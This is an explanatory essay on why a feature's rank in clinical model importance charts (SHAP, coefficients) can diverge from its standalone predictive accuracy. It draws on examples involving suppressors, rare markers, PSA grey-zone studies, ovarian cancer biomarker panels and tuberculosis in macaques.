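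Advice based on the chart could also be wrong. For the patient with a glucose of 135 and a 50-gram breakfast, entering 80 grams instead lowers the predicted probability of diabetes from 91% to 7%. If the patient had really eaten 30 grams more, glucose would have been 12 points higher, and the prediction would have stayed at 91%. Across all patients, the model's output is statistically independent of breakfast, because the subtraction removes all of breakfast's effect on glucose. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

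The question matters when a feature is legally or ethically sensitive. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. An accurate model would include sex to subtract that difference, so that it does not distort the predictions. An auditor who saw sex ranked high among the features might still suspect discrimination.

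### The case for reporting suppressors

The usual reply is that the model does use a suppressor, so a score that describes the model should reflect this. Chen and colleagues distinguish explanations that are "true to the model" from those "true to the data". They prefer the first for explaining a particular piece of software and the second for learning about a natural process.

They tested the first case with a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced the top ones, one after another, with their average values. Replacing the features ranked highest by marginal SHAP reduced the predicted risk of default much more than replacing those ranked highest by conditional SHAP. This shows that marginal SHAP identifies the inputs that change the model's output, but not that changing those inputs would make anyone more likely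 to repay a loan. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same distinction in auditing models for unequal treatment.

Leaving suppressors out of an audit could be dangerous. If a clerk typed 80 grams of carbohydrate instead of 50, a patient who probably has diabetes would appear healthy, and careless breakfast records would make the model predict worse than glucose alone. A hospital can guard against these errors only if it knows that the model depends on carbohydrate, but a score that satisfied the statistical association property would give carbohydrate a zero.

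Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues proved that conditional SHAP, which aims to be true to the data, also gives credit to suppressors. Chen and colleagues recommend this method for biological discovery because it shares credit among correlated genes. In their test, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, they found more of the true genes with conditional SHAP than with marginal SHAP.

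The dispute is partly about which kind of association an importance score should measure. Reyero Lobo and colleagues, whose rule is based on conditional association, think a feature's importance should correspond to the predictive power it gives the model. Carbohydrate is strongly associated with diabetes once glucose is known, so their rule requires a non-zero score. The statistical association property requires a score of zero, so no score can satisfy both.

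The statistical association property also excludes some features researchers would want to find. Suppose a drug halves the risk of stroke, doctors mostly prescribe it to patients at high risk, and half of all patients are at high risk.

| | Share who take the drug | Stroke risk without the drug | Stroke risk with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Low-risk patients | 25% | 10% | 5% |
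| All patients | 50% | 20% | 20% |

In this constructed example, 20% of patients who take the drug have a stroke, as do 20% of those who don't, so the drug's standalone AUC is 0.5. Under the property, the drug would have an importance of zero even though it prevents half of the strokes among those who take it. Wherever doctors give a treatment to the patients who need it most, its benefit and those patients' higher risk could plausibly come close to canceling out. In a mild case from Kundu and colleagues' simulations, one feature multiplied the odds of disease by 0.8 per standard deviation, but its mean differed by only about 0.06 standard deviations between people with and without the disease because it was correlated with a risk factor. Its AUC alone would be about 0.52.

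Exclusive-or leads to the same objection. Haufe and colleagues describe discovering genetic factors that affect a disease only through a complex interaction as an attractive use of explanation methods. If none of those factors were associated with the disease on its own, a method with the statistical association property could not identify any of them.

Martin and Haufe accept that examining features one at a time is insufficient for this reason. Their example is an outcome equal to the product of two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The example does not quite work, because the outcome occurs in half of the patients who have a given feature and in none of those who lack it, so each feature predicts the outcome on its own. With values of −1 and +1, the product is an exclusive-or, and neither feature predicts the outcome alone.

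Martin and Haufe point out that definitions of "suppressor" in the literature since 1941 partly contradict one another. They use a broad definition based on causal structure, which can include features that predict on their own, such as body mass index in their second example. Some other definitions make sense only for linear models.

The two sides disagree less than their formal rules suggest. Haufe and colleagues write that no single explanation can serve a regulator, a doctor and a developer at once, and Chen and colleagues think the choice of method depends on the application. The reply succeeds for the narrow question of which inputs change the model's output, but it does not justify the common inference from a feature's high rank to a claim about the disease. The statistical association property is a reasonable safeguard against that inference when a chart is meant to suggest candidates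 for a single test, but a poor one for research into treatments or interactions.

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's importance by how much knowing its value helps to predict the model's output, rather than by how the output responds when the value changes. The paper compares this method with SHAP on a diabetes model's prediction for a 30-year-old patient with a glucose of 99. Both methods ranked glucose first, but SHAP showed the patient's age as raising the predicted risk, while the new method showed it as lowering the risk. These results do not contradict each other, because a feature's value can make a high output less likely on average and still push the output up in combination with a patient's other values.

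Even an auditor who wants to see every input the model uses needs more than an importance score. *Feature salience* discusses image classifiers that give weight to a watermark. The watermark may be a suppressor, or the model may have learned a shortcut, for instance because one hospital stamps its images and also treats sicker patients. The paper notes that attribution scores alone cannot distinguish these two explanations. One proposed remedy is to remove correlations among the inputs before training, which *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines. Another is Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley, which uses a causal diagram and gives carbohydrate a score of zero.

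## Small signals, rare markers and narrow patient groups

A top-ranked feature can predict poorly on its own even if it has the same effect in every patient and corrects no other feature. One reason is that importance charts rank features relative to each other, so one can come first even when all of them are weak.

### The best of many weak features

In a constructed example, half of the patients have a disease, and a model uses twenty normally distributed features that are independent within each group. Patients with and without the disease differ by 0.5 standard deviations on one feature and by 0.3 on each of the other nineteen. As with the uncorrelated markers in the previous section, the squared differences add up:

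D² = 0.5² + 19 × 0.3² = 1.96

The model therefore separates the groups by 1.4 standard deviations and has an AUC of 0.839. The top feature alone has an AUC of 0.638, and each of the others has 0.584. On the log-odds scale, the top feature's mean absolute SHAP is 0.41, compared with 0.24 for each of the others, so it has the longest bar. But it accounts for only 8% of the total, and a model refitted without it would still have an AUC of 0.822.

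Weak features add up this well only if they carry separate information. If every pair of features had a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the best model's AUC would be just 0.682. The top feature's weight would also stand out more, at almost six times that of any other feature, but its AUC on its own would still be 0.638.

Gene variants far apart in the genome are inherited almost independently, so their signals should add up well, but each is usually very weak. Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues (2009), in *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, calculated an AUC of 0.64 for a 12-variant model of type 2 diabetes. If the 12 contributed equally and independently, each alone would have an AUC of about 0.54, and matching the constructed model would take about 90 of them. Some of the 12 had P-values as low as 10⁻³⁴, since even a very weak association can have a tiny P-value with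 enough participants.

Blood test results overlap much more. In *Ensemble Machine Learning Predicts Platinum Resistance in Ovarian Cancer Using Laboratory Data*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 322 women who received platinum-based chemotherapy. The cancer was resistant in 91 of them, meaning it returned within six months of the last dose. The other 231 had no recurrence for at least a year. The researchers excluded women whose cancer returned between six months and a year, which probably made the two groups easier to tell apart.

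Even so, none of the 62 features tested predicted resistance well on its own. Age was the best, with an AUC of 0.623, followed by the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes (two types of white blood cell) at 0.607 and granulocytes, a group of white cells that includes neutrophils, at 0.603. These figures may be slightly too high, because in a study of this size the best of 62 independent features with no predictive value would typically reach about 0.59 by chance.

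Peng and colleagues then paired each of 14 methods for selecting ten features with each of 12 learning algorithms. The best of the 168 resulting models had an AUC of 0.656. Ten independent features as good as age would together have reached 0.84, but most of the tests were weaker than age and many were correlated. For example, white cell count, granulocyte count, platelets and the clotting protein fibrinogen tended to rise together.

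A weighted average of the ten best models in each round of cross-validation reached an AUC of 0.760 (95% confidence interval 0.683 to 0.837). Peng and colleagues chose the ten models, their weights and the cut-off using the same patients they used to measure this AUC. Each round had only about 18 women with resistant cancer in its validation group, so a single model's AUC had a standard error of about 0.08. With errors that large, picking the best ten of 168 models favours those that scored well by chance, and the true AUC is probably below 0.760. The weighted average was not significantly better than the best single model.

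The neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio was among the features the best models used most often, and it ranked near the top by SHAP. All the features had SHAP values between -0.06 and 0.06. Peng and colleagues interpret these small values as evidence that several abnormalities act in synergy. But small SHAP values are not evidence of an interaction, because each feature also has a small share of the total in the constructed example, where the features only add up.

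### Strong associations with rare markers

A feature can be very strongly associated with the outcome and still have a low AUC if few patients have it. Suppose 2% of patients carry a marker that gives them an 80% risk of a disease, while everybody else has a 10% risk. The table shows what happens to 10,000 patients.

| | With the disease | Without the disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
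| Non-carriers | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| All patients | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The odds of disease are 160 to 40, or 4, for carriers and 980 to 8,820, or 0.11, for non-carriers, which gives an odds ratio of 36. However, the marker identifies only 160 of the 1,140 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 14%. Its specificity is 99.5%. For a yes-or-no feature, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here is 0.57.

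In a logistic regression, the marker's weight is 3.58, the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. In the next table, the two risks stay at 80% and 10%, and only the marker's frequency changes.

| Patients who carry the marker | Weight | Standardized coefficient | Mean absolute SHAP (log-odds) | Standalone AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.58 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 3.58 | 1.08 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
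| 50% | 3.58 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0.85 |

Suppose the model also includes a normally distributed laboratory value with a weight of 0.5 per standard deviation and an AUC of about 0.64 on its own. The rare marker ranks far above it by raw weight, but the two are about equal by standardized coefficient. The laboratory value ranks well ahead by mean absolute SHAP (0.40 against 0.14), because the marker's SHAP value is 3.51 in carriers but only −0.07 in the other 98% of patients. A ranking by mean absolute SHAP is therefore less likely than one by coefficient to put a rare marker first, but it could also lead a reader to overlook a test that matters a great deal to the few people who test positive.

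Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance*, warn against judging a marker's accuracy by its odds ratio. For a yes-or-no marker, they write the relation as

odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

Many combinations of sensitivity and specificity give the same odds ratio. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% also has an odds ratio of 36, but it finds almost six times the share of cases that the rare marker does.

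Epidemiologists consider much smaller odds ratios strong. Pepe and colleagues cite oestrogen replacement therapy without a progestin, which roughly triples the risk of endometrial cancer. A marker with an odds ratio of 3 that wrongly flags 10% of people without the disease finds only 25% of those who have it. To find 80% of them, it would have to flag almost 60% of the people without the disease. Such a marker can still help health services decide which groups to offer screening or prevention, because people with the marker have three times the risk of those without it.

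Continuous markers need similarly strong associations to predict well on their own. Even if the odds of disease multiply by 16 for every two-standard-deviation increase in a marker, a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of people without the disease misses more than 40% of cases. The top feature in the constructed example of twenty features has an odds ratio of only 2.7 for the same increase.

The odds ratio of a continuous marker depends on the marker's unit, as a raw regression weight does. In the platinum-resistance study, fibrin degradation products, which the body makes when it breaks down blood clots, had an odds ratio of 2.45 per unit. The neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio had a lower odds ratio, 1.14, but a higher AUC.

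Jakobsdottir and colleagues extended the argument to genetics, showing that a yes-or-no marker with an odds ratio of 50 can have a sensitivity of only 55% and an AUC of 0.76. If each copy of a gene variant multiplies the odds of disease by 3, the variant's AUC cannot exceed 0.70, however common it is. Three variants associated with age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, reached a higher AUC of 0.79 together, and two of them roughly tripled the odds of disease per copy. But a cut-off that found about 74% of cases also flagged 31% of people without the disease. If 5.5% of people have the disease, which the researchers consider realistic from the age of 65, only 12% of those flagged would have it.

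### Patients selected by the feature itself

A common feature with a strong effect can also look weak if a study includes only patients with similar values of it. Suppose a marker has ten equally common levels, and the risk of disease rises steadily from 5% at the lowest level to 95% at the highest.

| Patients in the study | Range of risk | Mean absolute SHAP | Standalone AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
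| All ten levels | 5% to 95% | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Levels 4 to 7 | 35% to 65% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Levels 5 and 6 | 45% to 55% | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The relation between the marker and the disease is the same in every row. If developers trained a model on all ten levels, the marker could easily rank first. A clinic that sees only patients at levels 5 and 6 would find the marker almost useless on its own. The clinic could detect the mismatch by recalculating SHAP values for its own patients, because the mean absolute value would fall from 0.25 to 0.05.

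Doctors often create such narrow groups by using a test to decide who needs further investigation. A well-studied example is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made by the prostate. Cancer can raise PSA levels, but so can inflammation or benign enlargement of the prostate. Doctors call levels between 4 and 10 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) the grey zone because benign conditions so often cause them.

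*Determining the optimal cutoff value of prostate-specific antigen density* (Jamshidi, Akbarzadehpasha and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 men with PSA in the grey zone who had a prostate biopsy. Biopsies found cancer in 171 and benign enlargement in the other 229. Mean PSA was 7.65 ng/mL in men with cancer and 7.10 in men without.

| Measurement | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| PSA | 0.58 | 0.53 to 0.64 |
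| Prostate volume, measured by rectal ultrasound | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| PSA density (PSA divided by volume) | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.78 |

PSA adds very little to the accuracy of PSA density in these men. Prostate volume alone, with smaller prostates counted as more suspicious, has an accuracy within 0.03 of that of PSA density, and the two confidence intervals largely overlap. PSA cannot vary much in this group because every man's level is between 4 and 10. Among the men without cancer, the standard deviation of PSA was 25% of its mean, compared with 46% for volume, so differences in PSA density mostly reflect differences in volume.

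When Jamshidi and colleagues put PSA density and prostate volume into the same regression, density was strongly associated with cancer and volume no longer was (P = 0.564), which they attribute to density already containing the information about volume. A reader who saw density at the top of an importance chart and volume near the bottom might credit PSA with accuracy that comes mainly from volume.

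Liu, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Using clinical parameters to predict prostate cancer and reduce the unnecessary biopsy*, got an even clearer result in 235 grey-zone men, 56 of whom had cancer. Prostate volume alone had an AUC of 0.68. PSA density, which divides PSA by volume, had an AUC of 0.67, so including PSA did not improve prediction. Median PSA was almost the same in men with cancer (7.5 ng/mL) and men without it (7.2 ng/mL).

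PSA may still be relevant to these men's risk. Prostate volume probably predicts cancer partly because every man in these studies had a raised PSA. A large prostate can produce a PSA of 7 without cancer, but a small one is less likely to. Biopsies may also miss more tumours in large prostates, because the needles sample a smaller share of the tissue.

Selecting patients can even reverse the direction of an association. *The value of adjusted PSAD in prostate cancer detection* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported an AUC of 0.633 for PSA in 410 men who had a biopsy. Among the 170 in the grey zone, the AUC was 0.364 (95% confidence interval 0.271 to 0.457), so men with cancer tended to have lower PSA than men without it.

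The hospital's biopsy rules may explain why PSA had an AUC of only 0.364. Doctors offered a biopsy to every man with a PSA above 10, but a man in the grey zone also needed another suspicious finding, such as a nodule or an abnormal PSA density. If the density limit is 0.15, a man with a PSA of 4.5 exceeds it only if his prostate is smaller than 30 millilitres, while a man with a PSA of 9 exceeds it at any volume below 60. The men with lower PSA who had a biopsy would then tend to have smaller prostates and more cancer. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. A developer could raise the AUC to 0.636 by reversing the sign of PSA, but the resulting rule would probably fail in hospitals with different biopsy criteria.

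### Comparisons with healthy people

PSA looks much better in studies that compare cancer patients with healthy men. *Combination of serum TBL1XR1, MFAP5, and PSA as diagnostic biomarkers* (Wu, Lin and Lin, 2026) compared 66 prostate cancer patients with 60 healthy men of similar age and reported an AUC of 0.901 for PSA.

| PSA (ng/mL) | Healthy men | Men with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 42 | 4 |
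| Above 4, up to 10 | 18 | 55 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 7 |

Knowing only which of these three bands each man was in would give an AUC of 0.84. Most of the separation therefore comes from whether a man's level is above or below 4 ng/mL, and everyone in the study by Jamshidi and colleagues was above it.

The studies differ in their comparison groups as well as in the range of PSA. The men without cancer in the biopsy study all had benign enlargement, which raises PSA, and these are the men a urologist has to tell apart from cancer patients. A comparison with healthy men leaves out most of these difficult cases. Even among the 73 men in the middle band, PSA had an AUC between 0.68 and 0.85, calculated from the table and the overall AUC, compared with 0.58 in the biopsy study. This estimate is rough because the band included only 18 healthy men.

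The cancers also differed in grade. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 45% of the men with cancer had one of the two lowest grades, compared with 75% in the biopsy study. PSA detects high-grade cancer more accurately than cancer in general. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2005) reports an AUC of 0.678 for any cancer and 0.827 for cancers with a Gleason grade of 8 or more, among 5,587 men who had at least one biopsy during a prevention trial. Higher Gleason grades mean more abnormal tissue.

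Similar problems affect studies of many other tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the patients in such comparisons as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review of 184 studies in which designs that recruited patients and controls separately overestimated performance about threefold. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* examined 487 studies and also found the highest accuracy in studies that used severe cases and healthy controls. Their diagnostic odds ratios were 4.9 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so this estimate alone is weak evidence. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that this design affects accuracy estimates.

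Recruiting from the general population does not solve the problem if the test result determines who gets a diagnosis. Jen, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test*, analysed 20,687 men in a Finnish screening trial. Doctors referred men with a PSA of 4 or more for a biopsy and gave those between 3 and 4 a further test first. Men below 3 generally had no biopsy, so their cancers counted only if diagnosed in the four years before the next screening.

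If every man without a diagnosis counts as free of cancer, PSA has an AUC of 0.959. Jen and colleagues estimated that the screening missed cancers in about 417 men with a PSA below 4, and including them lowered the AUC to 0.770. This correction assumes that a detectable cancer takes an average of 6.75 years to cause symptoms, but assumptions between 5 and 10 years still lowered the AUC by 0.150 to 0.194.

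In the prevention trial, the researchers recommended a biopsy to every man without a cancer diagnosis after seven years, whatever his PSA. This made missed cancers less of a problem, but the trial had admitted only men with a PSA of 3.0 or less, which narrowed the range of PSA values.

| Study | Men included | AUC of PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Had a biopsy, PSA 4 to 10 | 0.364 |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Had a biopsy, PSA 4 to 10 | 0.58 |
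| Wang and colleagues | Had a biopsy, PSA up to 100 | 0.633 |
| Ankerst and colleagues | Prevention trial, PSA 3.0 or less at entry | 0.678 |
| Jen and colleagues | Screening trial, corrected for missed cancers | 0.770 |
| Wu and colleagues | Cancer patients and healthy men | 0.901 |
| Jen and colleagues | Screening trial, uncorrected | 0.959 |

A model trained on the men in the study by Wu and colleagues would probably rank PSA near the top. That rank would be little help to a urologist deciding whether a man with a PSA of 7 needs a biopsy. The urologist has to compare him with other men in the grey zone, among whom PSA alone had an AUC of 0.58 or less.

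## What published clinical classifiers show

Researchers need both figures for the same kind of patients to check whether a feature's role in a model matches its accuracy on its own. La Cava and colleagues found that one-feature regressions agreed poorly with other importance scores. That finding doesn't explain the disagreement, but studies of single diseases give more detail.

### Two weak proteins in an ovarian tumour model

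Surgeons want to know whether an ovarian mass is likely to be cancer before they remove it. Watrowski, Obermayr and colleagues (2022), in *Biomarker-Based Models for Preoperative Assessment of Adnexal Mass*, developed blood tests for this purpose using samples from 356 women at five European centres, 250 with malignant or borderline tumours and 106 with benign ones. They fitted their models to data from 279 women in Berlin, Freiburg and Vienna, then tested them on the other 77, from Innsbruck and Leuven, of whom 47 had malignant or borderline tumours and 30 had benign ones.

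The researchers measured six proteins and used elastic-net regression, a form of logistic regression that shrinks the weights and sets some to zero. The regression kept CA125 (the most widely used blood marker for ovarian cancer), osteopontin, prolactin and macrophage migration inhibitory factor (MIF), and dropped HE4 and leptin. The table gives the AUCs in the 77 validation patients.

| Predictor | In the four-protein model? | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
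|---|---|---|---|
| CA125 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Osteopontin | Yes | 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| HE4 | No | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Leptin | No | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| MIF | Yes | 0.55 | 0.42 to 0.68 |
| Prolactin | Yes | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.64 |
| Four-protein model | | 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.91 |

The regression kept the two proteins with the lowest standalone accuracy and dropped two that did better. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.98 in the training patients but 0.82 in the validation patients, lower than CA125 alone. The confidence intervals overlap, so the panel may not be worse than CA125, but there is no sign that the other three proteins helped.

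These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that a protein can contribute to a model yet predict poorly alone. The regression selected the proteins in one group of women, but the single-protein AUCs come from another, so MIF and prolactin may have predicted better alone in the training patients. A selected protein also need not rank highly, since even one with a tiny weight counts as selected. Finally, the confidence intervals are wide, so either protein may still have some predictive value on its own.

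At its best cut-off, prolactin flagged 11 women, 10 of whom had malignant or borderline tumours (specificity 97%, sensitivity 21%). But the researchers chose that cut-off using the same 77 women they tested it on, and in a study of this size, the best cut-off for a protein with no predictive value would do at least as well roughly 30% of the time.

Other combinations did better without MIF. The Copenhagen Index, an existing formula that uses CA125, HE4 and age, had an AUC of 0.92, and an earlier model by the same group, which used all the proteins except MIF, had an AUC of 0.90. Combining strong single markers doesn't guarantee a good model. A modified version of another formula, ROMA, had an AUC of only 0.54, although it contains CA125 and HE4. Watrowski and colleagues attribute this to its use of two age groups, under 50 and 50 or over, instead of exact age.

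### Possible reasons for the weak results

Average MIF was 1,788 picograms per millilitre in the training patients and 147 in the validation patients. This twelvefold difference suggests that the patients or the samples differed in some way, but a uniform change in scale would not lower the AUC. Watrowski and colleagues also found that women with benign tumours and women with malignant ones had similar average MIF levels at one of the two validation centres, which is more relevant to the AUC. They ruled out a laboratory error and attributed the result to natural variation.

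MIF's accuracy may also depend on the comparison group, as PSA's does. *Diagnostic markers for the detection of ovarian cancer in BRCA1 mutation carriers* (Gschwantler-Kaulich et al., 2017) compared cancer patients with healthy women, and MIF was one of the two best single markers. Watrowski and colleagues cite another study in which MIF did not differ significantly between malignant and benign tumours. The comparison group could explain a low AUC in the validation patients, but not why the regression selected MIF, because the training patients without cancer also had benign tumours.

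Prolactin could be a suppressor. Its correlation with osteopontin was above 0.5, one of only two correlations that high among the predictors. If the correlation was 0.5 within each group of patients and prolactin had no predictive value of its own, the formula for two normally distributed markers implies that adding prolactin would raise osteopontin's AUC from 0.81 to about 0.84. This explanation is plausible, but Watrowski and colleagues did not test it or check for interactions. A model that overfitted its training patients could also have kept either protein by chance.

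One result counts against the idea that the weaker proteins added information CA125 lacked. Among the 38 validation patients with normal CA125, 11 had malignant or borderline tumours, and the four-protein model had an AUC of 0.51, close to chance. If the other proteins had added useful information, the model should have predicted better in this group. But the confidence interval runs from 0.27 to 0.75, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

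For prolactin, we have better evidence about why earlier studies found it so promising. *Effects of Blood Collection Conditions on Ovarian Cancer Serum Markers* (Thorpe, Duan and colleagues, 2007) compared blood that women gave at a clinic 1 to 39 days before surgery with blood taken after anaesthesia but before the first incision. Thirty women gave both samples.

| Group | Median prolactin at the clinic (ng/mL) | Median prolactin after anaesthesia (ng/mL) |
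|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 10.8 | 99.2 |
| Benign ovarian disease | 7.7 | 68.6 |
| Surgery, but normal ovaries | 15.8 (two women) | 108.1 |
| Healthy women | 9.9 | No surgery |

Prolactin did not distinguish cancer patients from healthy women when both groups gave blood at a clinic (AUC 0.497). It would look like an excellent marker if the patients' samples were instead taken under anaesthesia and compared with the healthy women's clinic samples. After adjusting for when the women gave blood, Thorpe and colleagues found no significant link between prolactin and cancer (P = 0.69), whereas CA125 and MIF were higher in cancer patients regardless of timing. Anaesthesia or the stress of surgery could have raised prolactin, but the study cannot separate their effects.

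Watrowski and colleagues took blood from all their patients 24 to 48 hours before surgery, which should have avoided most of this bias. Their AUC of 0.51 for prolactin is almost the same as the 0.497 in the clinic samples. It is therefore fairly clear that prolactin predicts poorly on its own because it has little or no relation to ovarian cancer once the samples are comparable. Why it was selected for the model remains unexplained.

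### OvaSure

The idea of combining these proteins came from an earlier test that was sold only briefly. In *Diagnostic markers for early detection of ovarian cancer*, Visintin, Feng and colleagues (2008) measured CA125, prolactin, osteopontin, leptin, MIF and insulin-like growth factor II in 156 women with newly diagnosed ovarian cancer and 362 healthy women. They reported that no single marker separated the two groups well enough. In a test set of 43 patients and 181 healthy women, their chosen six-marker model made three errors, for a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 99.4%.

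The laboratory company LabCorp launched the test as OvaSure on 23 June 2008, for women at high risk of ovarian cancer (LabCorp, 2008). On 7 August, Steven Gutman of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to the company that the test lacked adequate clinical validation and could harm public health (*OvaSure™ Manufacturer Letter*, Gutman, 2008). He objected that the study had compared clearly healthy women with women who already had cancer. Doctors would use the test on women who might have cancer, and it is harder to tell which of them do.

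According to Watrowski and colleagues, critics also argued that the Yale researchers had combined training and validation data in a way that improved the results. The published positive predictive value, the share of women with a positive test who have cancer, was 99.3%. That figure applies when half of the women tested have cancer, but critics put the expected share in a screening population at 0.04%.

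| Per 100,000 women, 40 with cancer | Cancers found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sensitivity and specificity | 38 | 552 | 6.5% |
| Re-estimated: 84% and 95% | 34 | 4,998 | 0.7% |

The share with cancer would be higher among high-risk women. Even if it were ten times as high, the re-estimated figures would give a positive predictive value of only about 6%.

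The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) of 29 September cited LabCorp on legal grounds for selling OvaSure without marketing clearance or approval. In its reply of 20 October, LabCorp (2008) disputed the FDA's authority over tests that laboratories develop themselves and maintained that the test benefited women, but it withdrew the test effective 24 October.

OvaSure's withdrawal shows how important it is to test a combination of individually inadequate markers in the right patients, but it doesn't prove that such markers cannot work together. Thorpe and colleagues had published their prolactin results a few months before the launch. A difference in how patients and healthy women gave blood could have inflated the panel's accuracy too, but Thorpe's group did not test the panel itself, so this is only a possible explanation.

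A stricter test used blood taken before diagnosis. In *A framework for evaluating biomarkers for early detection*, Bast, Berg and colleagues evaluated five ovarian cancer panels of six to eight markers each, using samples from a large US screening trial. They compared 67 women diagnosed within a year of giving blood with 476 similar women without cancer. One panel performed about as well as CA125 alone, with an AUC of 0.892, and the other four did worse. A new model drawn from all 28 available markers did not beat CA125 either.

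Some later panels have improved on CA125. *Osteopontin, Macrophage Migration Inhibitory Factor and Anti-Interleukin-8 Autoantibodies Complement CA125* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) combined those three markers with CA125. In an independent set of 71 patients with early-stage cancer and 131 healthy women, the AUC rose from 0.947 to 0.974. *Automated Assay of a Four-Protein Biomarker Panel for Improved Detection* (Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested the same four proteins that Watrowski and colleagues' regression selected, and reported an accuracy of 91%, compared with 85% for CA125 alone. Both studies used healthy women for comparison, so they do not establish that the panels can distinguish cancer from benign tumours.

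### Features that are significant only together

AlRubaian, Azam and colleagues (2025), in *Novel growth pattern‐specific digital marker of TILs improves stratification of lung adenocarcinoma*, reported a different kind of gap. They used software to count areas with immune cells inside the tumour, immune cells in the surrounding tissue, and dead tissue in microscope images from 433 patients with lung adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer. They counted these separately for each growth pattern, such as solid or papillary, because they suspected that the effects of immune cells vary by pattern.

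The researchers then used the features to predict survival. No feature was statistically significantly associated with survival by itself. In a model with all the features, three had P-values below 0.05 and a fourth had 0.072. The researchers suggest that these features may predict survival only in combination with the others.

A P-value in such a model tests whether a feature's weight could be zero when the other features are in the model. It doesn't measure how well the feature, or the whole model, ranks patients. For example, in a study with 5,000 patients in each group, a feature with an AUC of 0.52 would have a P-value of about 0.0005.

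The lung cancer model separated patients into higher-risk and lower-risk groups with a P-value below 0.0001, but its C-index in cross-validation was only 0.594. The C-index is the equivalent of the AUC for survival times. It is the share of patient pairs, among those whose order of death is known, in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died first. The model was therefore wrong for about four pairs in ten. The paper also gives a C-index of 0.723 when comparing the model with tumour grades. This is far above every cross-validated figure, so it probably includes patients whose data were used to fit the model.

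Chance could also account for the three significant features. The researchers calculated four summaries (the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation) of three counts in four growth patterns, which makes 48 features. If all 48 were in the model and none had any effect, about two would have P-values below 0.05.

Luke and Collins (2008), in *Examining the significance of fingerprint-based classifiers*, showed that classifiers can appear accurate by chance. They created datasets in which every patient had 300 random values, then searched for combinations that separated invented cases from invented controls. With 60 cases and 60 controls, they found decision trees with at most seven splits whose sensitivity and specificity averaged more than 85%. With 300 of each, another kind of classifier using seven features averaged about 90%. They could divide the patients into training and test sets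 afterwards and get good results in both, because the search had already used everyone's data. Cross-validation protects the lung cancer model's C-index from this problem, but not the P-values of its features.

In their SHAP analysis, the researchers list the presence and average amount of dead tissue in solid areas among the main contributors to predicted risk. None of the contributors they name is among the three features with P-values below 0.05, although one of those three, the maximum amount of dead tissue in solid areas, is closely related.

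AlRubaian and colleagues' explanation is that the immune response matters differently in each growth pattern. The C-index was 0.523 when they used counts for the whole tumour and 0.594 when they divided the same counts by pattern. But the divided counts also depend on how much of each pattern a tumour contains, which may explain part of the improvement. Adding those percentages to the whole-tumour counts raised the C-index to 0.548. The joint P-values could also arise because four summaries of the same count overlap heavily, so their weights can correct one another. The results are compatible with the interaction with growth pattern that the researchers assumed, but they do not rule out these alternatives.

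### Top-ranked features that also predict well alone

Rank and standalone accuracy agree closely when one or two features carry most of the information. In *Machine learning-based feature selection suggests circulating proteins as best at predicting*, Woodard, Mehra and colleagues (2026) studied 214 rhesus macaques exposed to tuberculosis bacteria, 134 of which developed active disease. They tested 31 features in three kinds of model with five-fold cross-validation, and calculated the AUC of each feature alone and its SHAP values.

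The number of bacteria in the lungs ranked first in two of the models and had a standalone AUC of 0.99. In the third model, a random forest, the blood level of C-reactive protein (CRP) at the end of the study ranked first, also with a standalone AUC of 0.99. Five features had AUCs above 0.90, all of them measurements of lung bacteria, CRP or the ratio of albumin to globulin in the blood. No other feature exceeded 0.80. In the random forest, the mean absolute SHAP value was 0.089 for final CRP and 0.074 for lung bacteria, compared with 0.010 for the final lymphocyte percentage.

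This agreement arises partly from how the researchers defined the outcome. They classed an animal as having active disease if it had raised CRP for three weeks, an abnormal chest X-ray, or live bacteria in fluid washed from its lungs. The count of lung bacteria measures almost the same thing as the third criterion, and the researchers obtained it only after the animals had died. These features help describe active tuberculosis but could not have forecast it at the start. None of the blood measurements taken before infection differed significantly between animals that later became ill and those that did not.

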